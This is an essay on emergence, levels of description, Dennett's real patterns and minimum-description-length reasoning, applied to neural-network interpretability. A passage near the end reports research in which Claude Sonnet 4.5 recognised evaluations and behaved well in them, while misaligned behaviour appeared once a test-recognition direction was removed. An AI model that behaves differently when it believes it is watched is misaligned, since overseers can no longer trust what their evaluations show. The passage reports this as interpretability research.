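Some philosophers would prefer to avoid the notion of levels. Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill, whom List quotes, accept that every whole may have smaller parts, but deny that all those parts come from the next level down. Jaegwon Kim pointed out that a slab of marble is not on a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble in it. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it is unclear which single level it would belong to. Markus Eronen argues that two better-defined notions, scale and composition, can replace levels for most purposes.

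Transformers support the sceptics' case. A neuron in a late layer reads from the residual stream, so its inputs come from all earlier layers and no neat sequence of levels leads up to it. In the simpler dog-head circuit, a sceptic could list the units that feed the detector and count the circuit's neurons and layers. It is hard to see what calling the detector "higher-level" would add to that description.

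Craver thinks the metaphor of levels is too basic to our thinking to abandon, and recommends stating which kind of level one means, which seems sensible. But the sceptics' argument is about whether things fall into a single hierarchy, and a macrostate can obey its own laws without belonging to one. For example, the gas law would hold even if no one could say which level of nature temperature belongs to.

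### Levels in the observer's detectors

In *Detection and emergence*, Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997) hold that levels come from the observer. They define a detector as any device that gives a yes-or-no response. In a hierarchy of detectors, each takes its inputs only from the level below, as when a listener recognises a word from its sounds and a phrase from its words.

To describe a system $S$, an observer lists the active detectors and the relations among them, using a set of descriptive tools $T$. The complexity $C$ of the system measures how much this description has to include. One more active detector, $D_k$, would normally make the description longer. Bonabeau and Dessalles say that something emerges when the description becomes shorter instead:

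$$C_{\text{after}}(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_k) < C_{\text{before}}(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_{k-1}).$$

This can happen because the new detector makes some of the others redundant. Once we recognise a word, we no longer need to list its sounds. Bonabeau and Dessalles conclude that nothing would emerge without human observers and their concepts.

An image classifier is a hierarchy of detectors, except that its units give graded responses. When the dog-head unit becomes active, "dog head" can replace a list of snouts, ears and fur in a description, so this counts as emergence. Bonabeau and Dessalles also count the detector's size against it. The size of a large circuit that responds only to a rare breed might therefore outweigh what it saves in description.

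They allow that the observer may be a computational device, so a later part of the network could be the observer, as it could on Hemmo and Shenker's account. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about humans, but it is the more useful part of the theory here. It works less well for transformers, whose neurons take inputs from more than the level immediately below.

Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, defend a similar view of order. Their example has four microstates, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. They measure disorder by the entropy of the probabilities:

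| Grouping | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The system becomes slightly more ordered under one grouping and less ordered under the other two. Gershenson and Heylighen infer that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a kind of system. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that order, like the entropy of mixing, is relative to a grouping.

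One proposal is to choose the representation in which the present state leaves the least uncertainty about the next. This rule alone would favour the trivial grouping of all states into a single cell, so an observer needs another reason to keep a distinction such as "dog head".

### Weak and strong emergence

McKenzie calls a property emergent if a whole has it but its individual parts do not. Detecting dog heads at any angle clearly qualifies, since neither of the circuit's two pathways does it alone. Craver's version requires that the property depend on how the parts are organised. Dog-head detection meets this requirement too, because rewiring the circuit would ruin the detector. The mass of a pile of sand does not, because rearranging the grains leaves it unchanged.

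Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the facts about the parts, though it may be surprising or very hard to derive. A strongly emergent property does not follow from those facts even in principle, so a complete theory would need additional basic laws to connect it to the parts.

The behaviour of an artificial network can be emergent only in the weak sense. Given the weights, the input and any random numbers used to choose tokens, a computer can work out every activation and output by simple arithmetic, without a further law about dog heads. Some philosophers believe that consciousness is strongly emergent, but even if they are right and some network is conscious, its outputs would still follow from the arithmetic. Claims of causal emergence in networks are therefore claims about weak emergence.

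List's argument seems to allow something stronger. A higher level may depend completely on a lower one even if no translation exists between their languages. If there are infinitely many possible microstates, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language has only countably many sentences. Almost all of these sets therefore have no sentence that describes them, and a higher-level fact might correspond to one of them.

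This argument does not apply to a stored network, because it has a finite number of states. If the two-neuron layer uses 16 bits for each activation, it has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible states. A very long sentence could list every state that counts as "dog head, strength 3". Such a translation always exists in principle, though nobody could write it out for a large network.

A higher level can be real even if its language translates completely into a lower-level one. On List's account, such a language still has its own set of worlds. The pressure of an ideal gas follows from the motions of its molecules, and pressure still obeys the gas law. The difficulty of deriving a property is not evidence that it belongs to a higher level. The parity of a million scrambled bits is tedious to work out by hand, but that alone gives us no reason to think the parity governs anything.

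### Whether a feature can cause anything

Kim's exclusion argument challenges the causal role of even weakly emergent properties. Suppose the two-neuron layer is in the state (3, 0), and a later neuron fires whenever $a + b$ is greater than 2. The sum cannot change unless the state changes, and the state, given the weights, is enough to make the later neuron fire. Unless the firing has two complete causes, the sum seems to play no part in causing it. Kim directed the argument at mental properties and their basis in the brain, but it applies equally well to network properties such as "dog head".

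Interventionists give the usual reply. They hold that one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. Changing the sum from 3 to 1 would stop the later neuron from firing, but changing the state from (3, 0) to (0, 3) would not. Christian List and Peter Menzies use such comparisons to argue that a higher-level property can make the difference to an effect, while its exact realisation is too specific to do so.

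Craver points out that nobody can change a whole without also changing whatever realises it. Critics infer that a proper experiment on the sum is impossible, since experimenters are supposed to hold other causes fixed and cannot hold $a$ and $b$ fixed while changing $a + b$. The philosopher James Woodward answers that the rule applies only to separate causes. A study of smoking should hold exposure to asbestos fixed, but it would make no sense to hold a sum's own components fixed.

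This reply works only for macrostates that have definite effects. If the later neuron used $a - b$, setting the sum to 3 would have no single result, because (3, 0) and (0, 3) would lead to different activations. Interchange interventions can test for this. If "dog head" is a cause in the interventionist sense, replacing a left-facing head with a right-facing one should leave its effects unchanged, and replacing it with a car should change them. The problem is less serious for the dog-head unit than for a feature spread over many neurons, because the unit's activation not only summarises the two pathways but is also a number that the computer stores and passes to the next layer.

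Another problem with Kim's argument is that it applies to neurons as well as features. A neuron's activation is itself a coarse description of electrical states in a chip, so if a sufficient cause at a lower level deprives features of causal power, it does the same to neurons. The argument therefore gives no reason to regard neurons as real and features as shorthand.

### Coarse variables before claims of emergence

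These requirements exclude much of what researchers have called emergence in language models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out that researchers often use the word for abilities that appear suddenly or that nobody trained for. A computer program may also suddenly start working when someone adds its last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

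Krakauer and colleagues ask for coarse variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour and screen off the weights and activations. If $X$ is the microstate, $Z$ the coarse variables and $Y$ the behaviour, screening off means that

$$P(Y \mid Z, X) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

Once we know $Z$, the remaining details do not improve our predictions. This is closely related to closure, except that $Z$ has to predict the network's behaviour instead of its own future. Krakauer and colleagues also look for at least some of five signs:

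- adding more components produces an organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system goes through something like a phase transition;
- the network compresses information and uses the compressed form;
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" sets a stricter standard for emergence in trained systems than in physical ones. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact, and nobody selected the atoms for that purpose. The paper calls this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts its individual weights using enormous amounts of text. An ability that looks new might already have been in that text, so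 behaviour alone cannot establish emergence, and researchers have to examine the network's internal organisation.

Jumps in benchmark scores therefore do not qualify by themselves. OthelloGPT is a stronger candidate. This transformer learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, but it formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues still have reservations, partly because another study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics, which would make it less compressed than it first appeared. They also think there is only weak evidence that the representation controls the model's choice of moves. They are more persuaded by unpublished work on an image network. As that network grew, its error on new data rose to a peak and then fell, and at the peak the statistics of its weights changed from one mathematical form to another.

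The dog-head unit meets some of these conditions. It compresses many different pictures into one number. The designers trained the network to name breeds, not to detect heads or form two mirrored pathways, so the unit is not simply a target that training imposed. But it cannot screen off the rest of the network on its own, because telling breeds apart also requires details such as ears and coat. To screen off the rest, a larger set of features would have to predict the breed as well as the full activations do.

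The network that learned clock arithmetic is a better candidate for a level. Its waves are a new set of basic elements, and its algorithm works on sums that were not in its training data. Researchers would still have to show that it meets the main requirement, which is that someone who knows the waves gains nothing by looking at the remaining activations.

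## Real patterns, compression and the analyst's purpose

Most coarse descriptions of networks leave some errors, so few will make the weights and activations redundant. Some philosophers defend a less strict standard. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real even if neuroscientists never find anything in the brain that matches them one by one. He answered that they can be real in the same way as a pattern in noisy data, and used data compression to explain what this means.

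### Bar codes with noise

Dennett's example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produces five black bars. It also flips some dots at random. Someone could send the picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

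If the program flips a fraction $p$ of the dots, the best general code for the exceptions takes about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A less efficient code uses ten bits to record the position of each exception. Describing the bars adds a few dozen bits to either total.

| Dots flipped | Bits for exceptions, position by position | Bits for exceptions, best code |
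|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

At 50 per cent noise, no code saves any bits, so the bar code is no longer in the data, even though the same program made the picture. At 25 per cent, someone who used the clumsy code would wrongly conclude that there was no pattern. Dennett's definition avoids this mistake because it depends on which descriptions exist, whether or not anyone has tried them. He adds that a noisy picture written as hexadecimal digits would look random to us, although the bars would still be there.

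### Two successful bets

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot in the picture with 33 per cent noise. Jones bets on the bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is easier to apply and he can place more bets. At even odds, Brown gains on average 0.90 of his stake per bet and Jones gains 0.34, so Jones earns as much if he bets about 2.6 times as often.

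Both patterns pass Dennett's test. The choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much time the analyst has to calculate. Dennett thinks the same can happen with beliefs. Two interpretations of a person might predict her behaviour equally well over many years and still disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster tonight. Each interpreter would treat their own failed predictions as noise, and no deeper fact would settle which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

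The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* contains a partial reply. To reproduce a signal's statistics, one can use a known method to build the smallest model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signal allows. Nobody had proved this model unique when the review appeared, but Shalizi and Moore's account gives a unique answer once the observables are fixed. If Jones and Brown both insisted on the best possible predictions, they would therefore reach equivalent models. They can disagree only because they can trade accuracy for brevity, and anyone who describes a large network in terms people can follow must make some such trade.

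### Counting the bits in an explanation

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects Dennett's idea to a two-part code, whose length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the explanation, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever else someone needs to recover the data exactly, such as a list of errors. The minimum description length principle is to choose the explanation with the smallest total, $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$.

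Suppose we record whether InceptionV1's dog-head unit fires on each of 1,024 pictures, and send the results to someone who already has the pictures. Picking out one picture takes ten bits. With invented figures for the explanations and errors, the totals might be:

| Description | Explanation | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every result | None | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| "Fires on dog heads" | 20 bits | 8 pictures, 80 bits | 100 bits |
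| "Fires on dog heads not seen from behind, and on bear heads" | 60 bits | 4 pictures, 40 bits | 100 bits |

The coarse and fine descriptions tie in total length, so length gives no reason to prefer either. Both are far shorter than the list, so both pick out real patterns. Changing the number of pictures would break the tie. At the same error rates, the coarse description takes 404 bits and the fine one 252 for 4,096 pictures, while for 256 pictures the coarse one takes 36 bits and the fine one 68. The best level of detail therefore depends on how much behaviour we want to describe, even though the network is the same in each case.

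This test is useful against contrived explanations. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied can make any algorithm fit, but a map that works as a lookup table is part of the explanation, and its entries make the explanation very long. For a sparse autoencoder, the length likewise includes both the dictionary and the reconstruction errors. Because activations are continuous, the length needed to encode those errors depends on how precisely the analyst wants to recover the activations.

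However, the network's own weights are a competing description that leaves no errors. A network with 20 billion weights takes $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ bits to store. If a coarse description leaves 100 bits of error per token, the weights give the shorter total description after 3.2 billion tokens. Compression alone would then favour the microscopic description.

Dennett's other main example, the Game of Life, has the same feature. In this cellular automaton, small groups of cells called gliders travel across the grid, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar objects. The starting grid and the rule determine everything that happens, so they are a complete and fairly short description of the whole history. Thinking about chess instead saves work, because an observer can guess the next move in their head rather than update a few trillion cells through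 a few hundred thousand steps. Coarse descriptions of networks have a similar advantage, so a good test should count the computation a description requires as well as its length.

### Ladyman and Ross's stricter test

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross define real patterns partly in terms of computation. Their definition, which McAllister (2026) quotes in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, uses "logical depth", roughly the amount of computation it takes to produce data from a short program. A real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases. It must also have a model that encodes something with less logical depth than a full list would have, and no other real pattern with less logical depth may already predict the same thing.

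On this definition, "fires on dog heads" is real if it predicts the unit's response to new pictures and no simpler description predicts it equally well. "Fires on dog heads in photographs taken before noon" is not real if leaving out the time of day makes the predictions no worse. The definition probably can't be used to choose between Jones's pattern and Brown's, though, because Jones's is simpler and Brown's predicts dots that Jones's cannot.

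McAllister reads the last condition as allowing only one real pattern in any data set, and objects that Ladyman and Ross give no reason for this limit. His reading seems too strict, since two patterns can both qualify if they predict different things. He also objects that the definition refers to what a physically possible device could compute, and so relies on current physics to determine what is real, when the patterns were supposed to be our evidence for that.

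### Which language to count in

"Fires on dog heads" takes 20 bits only because the receiver already knows what a dog's head looks like. A definition in pixels would take far more, possibly more than the description saves over 1,024 pictures. Conversely, a language with a single word for everything the fine description covers would break the tie in favour of that description.

Dennett considers an extreme case in which the sender gives the whole picture a name, such as "A", and transmits only that. The message is very short, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would take 900 bits on average if all pictures were equally likely. When someone coins a word for one set of data, the length of the description therefore has to include the word's definition.

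A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $U$ that prints the data $x$. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Anyone can turn a program in one language into a program in another by adding a translator at the front, and the translator's length does not depend on the data. For a very large data set this added length hardly matters, so people using different languages will agree on whether the data contain a lot of structure.

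The theorem is much less useful for choosing between two explanations. If $c$ is 5,000 bits, a change of language could reverse any difference smaller than 10,000 bits, and the two descriptions of the dog-head unit take only 100 bits each. The theorem also applies only to languages that can express every program, which a sparse autoencoder's language of directions cannot do. It needs many latents to cover the loop that represents the days of the week, while a language with a word for circles might describe it briefly.

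A further problem, as Gładziejewski points out, is that $K_U(x)$, the length of the shortest description of $x$, is not computable. A researcher can prove that a pattern exists by finding a short description, but failing to find one does not prove that there is no pattern.

### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister rejects the whole attempt to separate real patterns from spurious ones. He defines a pattern as any component that can be added to a remainder to give the data:

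$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x).$$

Any data $E$ can be written as any pattern $A$ of the same length plus some remainder $R_A$, so every data set contains every pattern with some amount of noise. Scientists do find several patterns in the same measurements. In the height of the sea's surface, for example, oceanographers see a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and a difference of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. One project's noise can also be another's signal. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their records, and a later researcher used those marks to measure how ozone levels had changed.

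McAllister argues that prediction cannot separate real patterns from the rest. A pattern that seems to fail on new data is still present there, with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be our own choice. He thinks compression cannot separate them either, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affected it. If one pattern had a real cause and a rival had none, we could make the rival compress the data better by changing the other causes at work. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to reflect structures in the world, since something must have caused every part of the data.

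His argument from causes is the weakest step. A shop that took £5 today could record this as £12 minus £7, but nothing need have caused a £12 component, because the causes fix the total and we chose how to split it. Dennett can also answer the point about arbitrary limits. If we subtract an unrelated random pattern from a picture of 900 dots, we have to send both the pattern and an equally random remainder, which takes about 1,800 bits, twice the length of the full list. The point at which a description becomes as long as the full list is not a convention in the way that a limit of 10 per cent noise would be.

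The objection about other causes is more serious for neural networks. Dennett's test can establish that there is a pattern in the data, but not what produced it. A pattern in a network's activations might come from the input text, which would explain why Heap and colleagues got interpretable latents from networks with random weights. In the cases McAllister discusses, scientists have only the data, but interpretability researchers can also run the same text through a different network, or edit the weights, and see whether the pattern survives.

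### Structure inside the model

A pattern in behaviour also need not have a counterpart inside the system. Dennett made pictures that look much like his bar code by a different process. He started with blurred bands of dots and repeatedly gave small groups of dots the colour of their majority, which sharpened the edges. He concludes that it can be reasonable to call such a picture a bar code even if we know that no program printed ten black dots followed by ten white ones. By the same reasoning, a language model might have beliefs in Dennett's sense without storing them as separate items.

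Interpretability researchers usually want more than this. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over its learned representations. They call this its ur-explanation. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer, and not just its outputs, match those of the network.

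We cannot check an account directly against the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an argument like List's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They argue first that a network that predicts new data very well probably has internal structure that corresponds to structure in the world, and then that an account that predicts the network's activations very well, layer by layer, probably corresponds to that internal structure.

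This is a good argument that successful accounts get something right, but it does not establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the ur-explanation is unique. In the network that copied its three inputs, two accounts, ($a$ AND $b$) AND $c$ and $a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$), both predicted the result of every swap. Success is also unremarkable if researchers built it into the account, as they can with a flexible enough alignment map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that current statistical tests may be much too weak to show that an account is faithful.

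They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. People understand an explanation through the concepts they already have, and someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we must also choose how to measure precision. This fits the two-part code, where neither the dog-head unit nor the pictures determine how many errors we should tolerate.

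Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists do not treat any one level of organisation as the correct one. On this view, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a problem only for people who assume that there is a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard still depends partly on the network, which determines whether an intervention works. They disagree with Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly about whether there is only one correct decomposition.

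### Choosing a level by what it lets one do

If several levels are real, researchers can choose the one that helps them most. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the final goal.

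*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. They did not need to know whether the direction was one of the model's basic units.

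The Google DeepMind team is more critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents, but it now thinks this taught it little. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team thinks complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, though it does not claim it is impossible.

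Some critics think that focusing narrowly on results will weaken those results. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that a tool that puts a model's thoughts into words can make them up. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but raises Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A method tuned to a proxy task may do well on that task without capturing anything useful elsewhere.

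### When success is evidence

A description's success for a purpose is evidence that the level it describes is real to the extent that a wrong description would probably have failed. Suppose an accurate description would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Success then multiplies the odds in favour of the accurate description over an arbitrary one by 18 if the arbitrary one would succeed 5 per cent of the time, but by only 1.06 if it would succeed 85 per cent of the time.

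Editing facts with a sparse autoencoder is close to the uninformative case, because Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders did it just as well as ordinary ones. The work on grokking is closer to the informative case. Researchers correctly predicted that networks would return to memorising, and that return would be surprising if the two competing circuits were only a convenient description.

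Success at a task the researchers did not have in mind is especially good evidence that a direction tracks a variable the model uses. The direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly affected how the model behaved in tests. The evidence would be stronger if it also predicted which unfamiliar prompts the model would describe as tests.

Even broad success does not show that a description is exactly true. Engineers use Newton's mechanics because it works very well at ordinary speeds, although it fails near the speed of light. A level can similarly be real over a limited range, so a feature that predicts a model's behaviour on ordinary text may be the wrong unit for unusual inputs.

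The poor results on unfamiliar data are harder to interpret. They count against using sparse autoencoder latents as a basis for classifiers, but less clearly against treating the latents as units of the network, because a network could use a feature that is a bad guide to the category the researchers wanted to detect.
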